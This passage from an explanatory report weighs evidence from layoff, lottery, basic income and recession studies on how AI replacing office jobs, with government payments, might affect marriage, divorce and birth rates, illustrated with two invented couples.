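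For marriage, the obvious comparison is with the American areas where imports destroyed women's factory jobs and marriage rose. Shourian (2025) similarly found that, among American women, a rise of 10 percentage points in women's potential pay relative to men's reduced marriage and lowered the number of children per woman by about 0.7. If the effect also worked in reverse, a modest fall in women's relative pay would produce a baby boom, which is not a safe prediction when so many couples rely on two salaries. These estimates probably make the loss of women's office jobs look better for marriage than it would be.

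There is no good precedent for couples in which both partners lose work. Marienthal had many families with nobody in work, but the researchers had no comparison village. Studies of a single layoff assume that the other partner can start or keep earning. Mai (2026) found that young childless wives often cut back on paid work after their husbands lost a job, particularly when both worked in the same industry, and that older couples tended to leave work together. Two married translators could lose far more than the couples in the closure studies, so those studies probably understate the effect on births. They may overstate the effect on divorce, because neither partner could afford to live alone.

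Falling pay could raise a couple's risk of breaking up even if both partners keep their jobs. Velilla, Molina and Chiappori (2025), in *The Price of Breaking Up*, studied American two-earner couples from 1999 to 2019 and found that large wage cuts raised that risk.

### How much of the lost pay comes back

Layoffs in the Nordic countries are the closest match to losing a job to AI and then receiving money from the government. Families in Finland and Norway lost only a few per cent of their income after a workplace closed, but Finnish births fell and Norwegian divorces rose. If only income mattered to families, losses this small should have had almost no effect on them.

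The cash experiments can't show this, because nobody in them had to swap a salary for a cheque.

The Nordic comparison has two weaknesses. Most displaced workers eventually found new jobs, which provided much of the cushion. Swedish unemployment insurance also covered much less of the lost pay after the first year. The results therefore describe people who had generous support for a while and then went back to work. The Nordic estimates are probably too low for people who never go back and live on a smaller payment.

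The other weakness applies to births and may have the opposite effect. Parental leave pay in Finland and Norway rewards women who find work before having a baby. A payment that didn't depend on work history would weaken that incentive, but would remove it only if it also replaced leave pay.

Manning and Aguirre cite a Danish study in which households cut their spending by only 30% of the income they had lost, partly because they could draw on savings. Clerks with little saved would have to cut more, so the same percentage fall in income could strain an American clerk's marriage more than the average Danish one.

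Irwin and Brown report that the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash to compensate people. The Nordic evidence somewhat supports putting jobs before cash, though none of these studies tested whether a government-created job would protect a marriage.

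### The Finnish basic income trial

In 2017 and 2018, Finland also paid a group of long-term unemployed people €560 a month in place of the minimum unemployment benefit, without requiring them to look for a job. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports less use of psychiatric drugs and fewer primary care visits for mental health during the trial, though most of the improvement faded afterwards. Employment barely changed. So a steady, unconditional payment can ease some of the strain of unemployment for people who remain out of work, at least while it lasts. This is relevant to couples because stress is one of the likelier reasons why layoffs end marriages, but these findings don't measure what happened to couples in the trial.

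Simanainen's *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (2025) uses the trial to study births among previously unemployed women. The trial is an imperfect test of whether money leads to births. The €560 roughly matched the benefit it replaced, so a woman who stayed unemployed was hardly better off. If she found a job, she kept the payment on top of her wages, which raised the financial gain from working and therefore the cost of time away from work. An earlier version of the study, *How Cash Incentives Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women*, describes these incentives as working against having a child.

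A basic income on top of wages would create the same incentive for anyone who could still get a job, but not for someone whose occupation had disappeared and who had no other work to move to. The Finnish women were already unemployed when the trial began, so their births cannot show how people respond to losing work.

### How long the loss lasts

The closure studies mostly describe people who could look for similar work at another firm. Unemployment in Norway stayed between 2.7% and 4.9% in the years Tyagi and colleagues studied, according to PsyPost's *New study reveals how male and female job loss disrupts family planning*. If AI removed most bookkeeping jobs, a bookkeeper's job loss could last for the rest of their career.

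In that case, the closure studies probably understate the risk of divorce, since Banzhaf found that it grew with each month the husband was out of work. The studies could predict too many births or too few, because women with no career to rebuild have less reason to delay having children but also less money.

Lottery prizes are a better guide to the effects of a permanent income than three-year cash experiments are. But unlike a prize, a government benefit can be cancelled, so lottery studies probably somewhat overestimate the effects of a payment that people expect the next government to cut.

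### How many people lose work together

Manning and colleagues warn that their scores work best when someone loses a job while related occupations stay healthy. If AI hits a whole cluster of occupations at once, a secretary's transferable skills are of little use because the other jobs that need them are disappearing too. The same limitation applies to every closure study.

Regional studies capture this better, but they describe towns built around factories, and office work is more spread out. Exposed occupations whose workers are least able to adapt make up 2.4% to 6.9% of jobs in American metropolitan areas, with the highest shares in smaller places such as college towns and state capitals. If AI removed a third of these jobs in the most affected area, that area would lose about 2.3% of its employment. That is roughly in the range of the import shock and large enough to matter for the marriage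 market, but most of those losing work would be women.

Closure studies could overstate how many divorces would follow if AI replaced office jobs, since divorce rates don't usually rise with unemployment. They also miss changes in the marriage market, so they are likely to understate the effect on marriage.

Neither kind of study can capture what would happen if AI made the country much richer while removing office jobs. Imports and robots made particular regions poorer. In a much richer country, the government could afford larger payments than people in any depressed factory town have received.

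### People whom nobody hires

Layoff studies cover people who lost a job, so they leave out a 23-year-old who sends out 200 applications and gets no offer. She usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, which depends on past earnings, so she may have no income.

In the closest case, Janet Currie and Hannes Schwandt found that American women who were young adults when unemployment was high had fewer children. Manning and Aguirre also cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession earn less for years.

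Recessions end, however, and most of those women eventually found work. If entry-level office jobs disappear permanently, the recession studies understate the effect. They overstate it if young people start in other kinds of work instead, and the 10% growth in less exposed occupations suggests that some are doing so. The studies might also overstate it because a recession threatens everyone's job, while experienced office workers have so far kept theirs, so a graduate's older boyfriend may still have steady work.

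### Two invented couples

Dana is 33, has one child and earns $45,000 as an office clerk. Her husband Luis earns $55,000 in a job that AI does not threaten. Her employer cuts her post, and the government pays her $12,000 a year, which replaces 27% of her pay. The couple's income before tax falls by a third, from $100,000 to $67,000. If Luis also received $12,000, it would fall by 21%.

Maya and Ben are both 24 and have been together since university. Each expected a marketing job with a starting salary of about $45,000. Neither has found a job, and each receives $12,000 a year.

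The table gives the nearest estimate for each couple.

| Outcome | Dana and Luis | Maya and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Already married | Texas and Illinois: no clear change. Swedish lottery, scaled to 20 years of payments: +6.6 points for single men |
| Divorce | Norway: 4 fewer per 1,000 couples over 8 years. Sweden: 34 more over 13 years | None |
| Births | Norway: little change in second births. Austria: 5% to 10% fewer births | American women who were young in a recession: fewer births, with no catching up |
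| Partner's earnings | Finland: very small response | None |
| Housework | United States: 6.4 more hours a week for her, 1.6 fewer for him | None |

**Dana's** column is fairly full, but the entries on divorce point in opposite directions. Both come from rich countries with generous benefits, Norway and Sweden, and both cover wives whose workplaces closed. We can't tell from these two numbers whether her marriage has become more or less secure.

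Adding the lottery estimate for wives, which implies 5 extra divorces per 100 for a payment of this size over twenty years, would count some of the cash's effect twice, because the Nordic figures already include the effect of whatever benefits the women received. The estimate also fits Dana poorly because Swedish winners got their money on top of their usual income, while hers has fallen from $45,000 to $12,000. That loss makes it harder for her to leave Luis than it was before, even if the payment makes it easier than it would be otherwise.

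The studies fit Dana least well on the size of her loss. Her family's income falls by a third, which is about eight times the 4% that Finnish couples lost on average when the woman's workplace closed. At the Danish rate, the couple would cut their spending by about $9,900 after losing $33,000 in income, but a family with a clerk's savings would probably have to cut much more. The Norwegian finding that a woman's job loss hardly affected second births seems especially doubtful here. It came from couples who lost little, and when the man's workplace closed, second births fell only among couples outside the top third by income. Dana and Luis might give up on a second child because they can't pay for one.

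The housework figure may apply better to Dana because it comes from American couples and measures how people use free time, which she will have whatever the cause of her layoff. It could still be wrong for her if she is out of work for years, because the survey compares years with and without a job loss, and most of those periods of unemployment were probably short.

**Maya and Ben** have mostly empty cells. They are not married and do not live together, so the estimates of divorce, housework and how a spouse's earnings respond do not apply to them. The two estimates for marriage measure the effect of cash on people who could look for work in an ordinary labour market. In Texas and Illinois the payment was the same $1,000 a month, but it ended after three years, and only a fifth of participants had a degree. The Swedish figure is for men only, and the estimated effect of a prize on single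 women was close to zero. Ben also gains no advantage over other men if every 24-year-old gets the money.

Maya and Ben's combined income is $24,000 higher than in their last year as students, but 73% lower than the $90,000 they expected. A register would record the increase. But if people decide about marriage by comparing their lives with what they expected, the shortfall is what matters, and none of the cash studies measured it.

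The remaining research, on recessions, fits the couple's age and problem but includes no payment. It suggests that Maya is more likely to remain childless. The existing estimates, even combined, cannot show whether $12,000 a year would change that, because the money might do little for a couple without careers or might be what allows them to start a family.

Maya and Ben are also an extreme case. Even among new graduates who are working or looking for work, more than nine in ten have a job, though not always the kind they trained for.

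### Forecasts of fewer marriages and births

The Institute for Family Studies reprinted *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, an essay by Daniel Hess, a researcher who wants higher birth rates. Hess thinks AI will probably lower births, though he accepts that the question isn't settled. He expects AI to disrupt young people's work and fears that AI companions will draw some of them away from dating. He also quotes the institute's Brad Wilcox, who thinks lost work and online entertainment together could "push marriage and fertility to new lows".

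The layoff and recession studies mostly agree with Hess that births fall. But after layoffs, births fell by only 5% to 10% or less among those directly affected. If 4% of women of childbearing age lost their jobs to AI and had 10% fewer births as a result, national births would fall by 0.4%. A large national decline would require far more layoffs, or fewer births among people who still have work.

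Worry about AI could lead people to have fewer children. *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that economic unpredictability is already putting young Americans off having children, and calls for a baby bonus. Uncertainty seems to reduce births in some of the layoff studies, but no one has shown that worry about AI has done so.

The forecast for marriage is weaker, because it relies on men losing more than women. Hess states this as a condition. Wilcox and Grant Martsolf centre their argument on it in the magazine Compact, writing that a man's work matters more for marriage than a woman's. They cite a study in which the risk of divorce was 33% higher if the husband was unemployed and no higher if the wife was. That appears to be Killewald's result, a correlation between men's working hours and divorce. The American import study is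 better evidence for their view of men's work, but it also found more marriages where women's jobs disappeared, and women hold most of the clerical jobs at risk. Costanzo found more marriages in areas exposed to AI, which also counts against the forecast, although this is a single result from a period with few layoffs.

Men's work may not matter more than women's for births either. *Structural Labor Market Change and Fertility in Norway* compares people in more and less routine jobs, since machines and offshoring tend to replace routine work. People in more routine jobs had about 0.04 fewer children for a typical difference in how routine the jobs were, and the figure was similar for men and women. Differences in age and education explain much of the raw gap, so the job itself may have only a small effect.

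The cash experiments, lotteries and factory closures cannot test the prediction about AI companions because they all took place before such software was common.

### Forecasts of offsetting effects

Adserà expects AI to widen differences between groups and does not predict whether total births will rise or fall. Women are more likely than men to work in exposed jobs, but in many of those jobs, such as teaching and care, AI could make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Clerks' pay could fall while teachers' pay rises. The Swedish robot study found a similar split between men with degrees and men with basic education.

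She also thinks teenage births are now so rare that a rise in them is unlikely to offset part of the fall among older women, as sometimes happened when men's factory jobs disappeared. The older studies may therefore understate how far total births would fall if AI replaced office jobs.

AI's effect on housework gives more reason for hope. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who estimated that within a decade machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks (44% for housework and 28% for caring for others). She suggests that this could make it easier for couples with two jobs to have children. The cases offer little support for the idea that free time alone raises births. Women who lost their jobs had plenty of time but had fewer children, and people who cut their hours in Texas and Illinois spent none of the extra time on childcare. But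 neither group resembles a couple who keep both salaries and have less housework to do.

The evidence on flexible work is stronger. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) found in *Work from Home and Fertility* that when the share of job advertisements offering home working rose by 10 percentage points in a woman's occupation and state, births in a given year were 4.5% higher. Adserà regards AI's effect here as ambiguous, because it could make work more flexible or let employers demand attention around the clock. Layoffs could also make work less flexible. Many office jobs can be done at home but most jobs in nursing homes and shops cannot, so a clerk who retrains as a care assistant might lose the option of working from home even if her new job pays as well as the old one. American women aged 20 to 39 told Davis and colleagues that losing that option would lower the number of children they planned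 by 0.10 on average, though people do not always have the number of children they plan.
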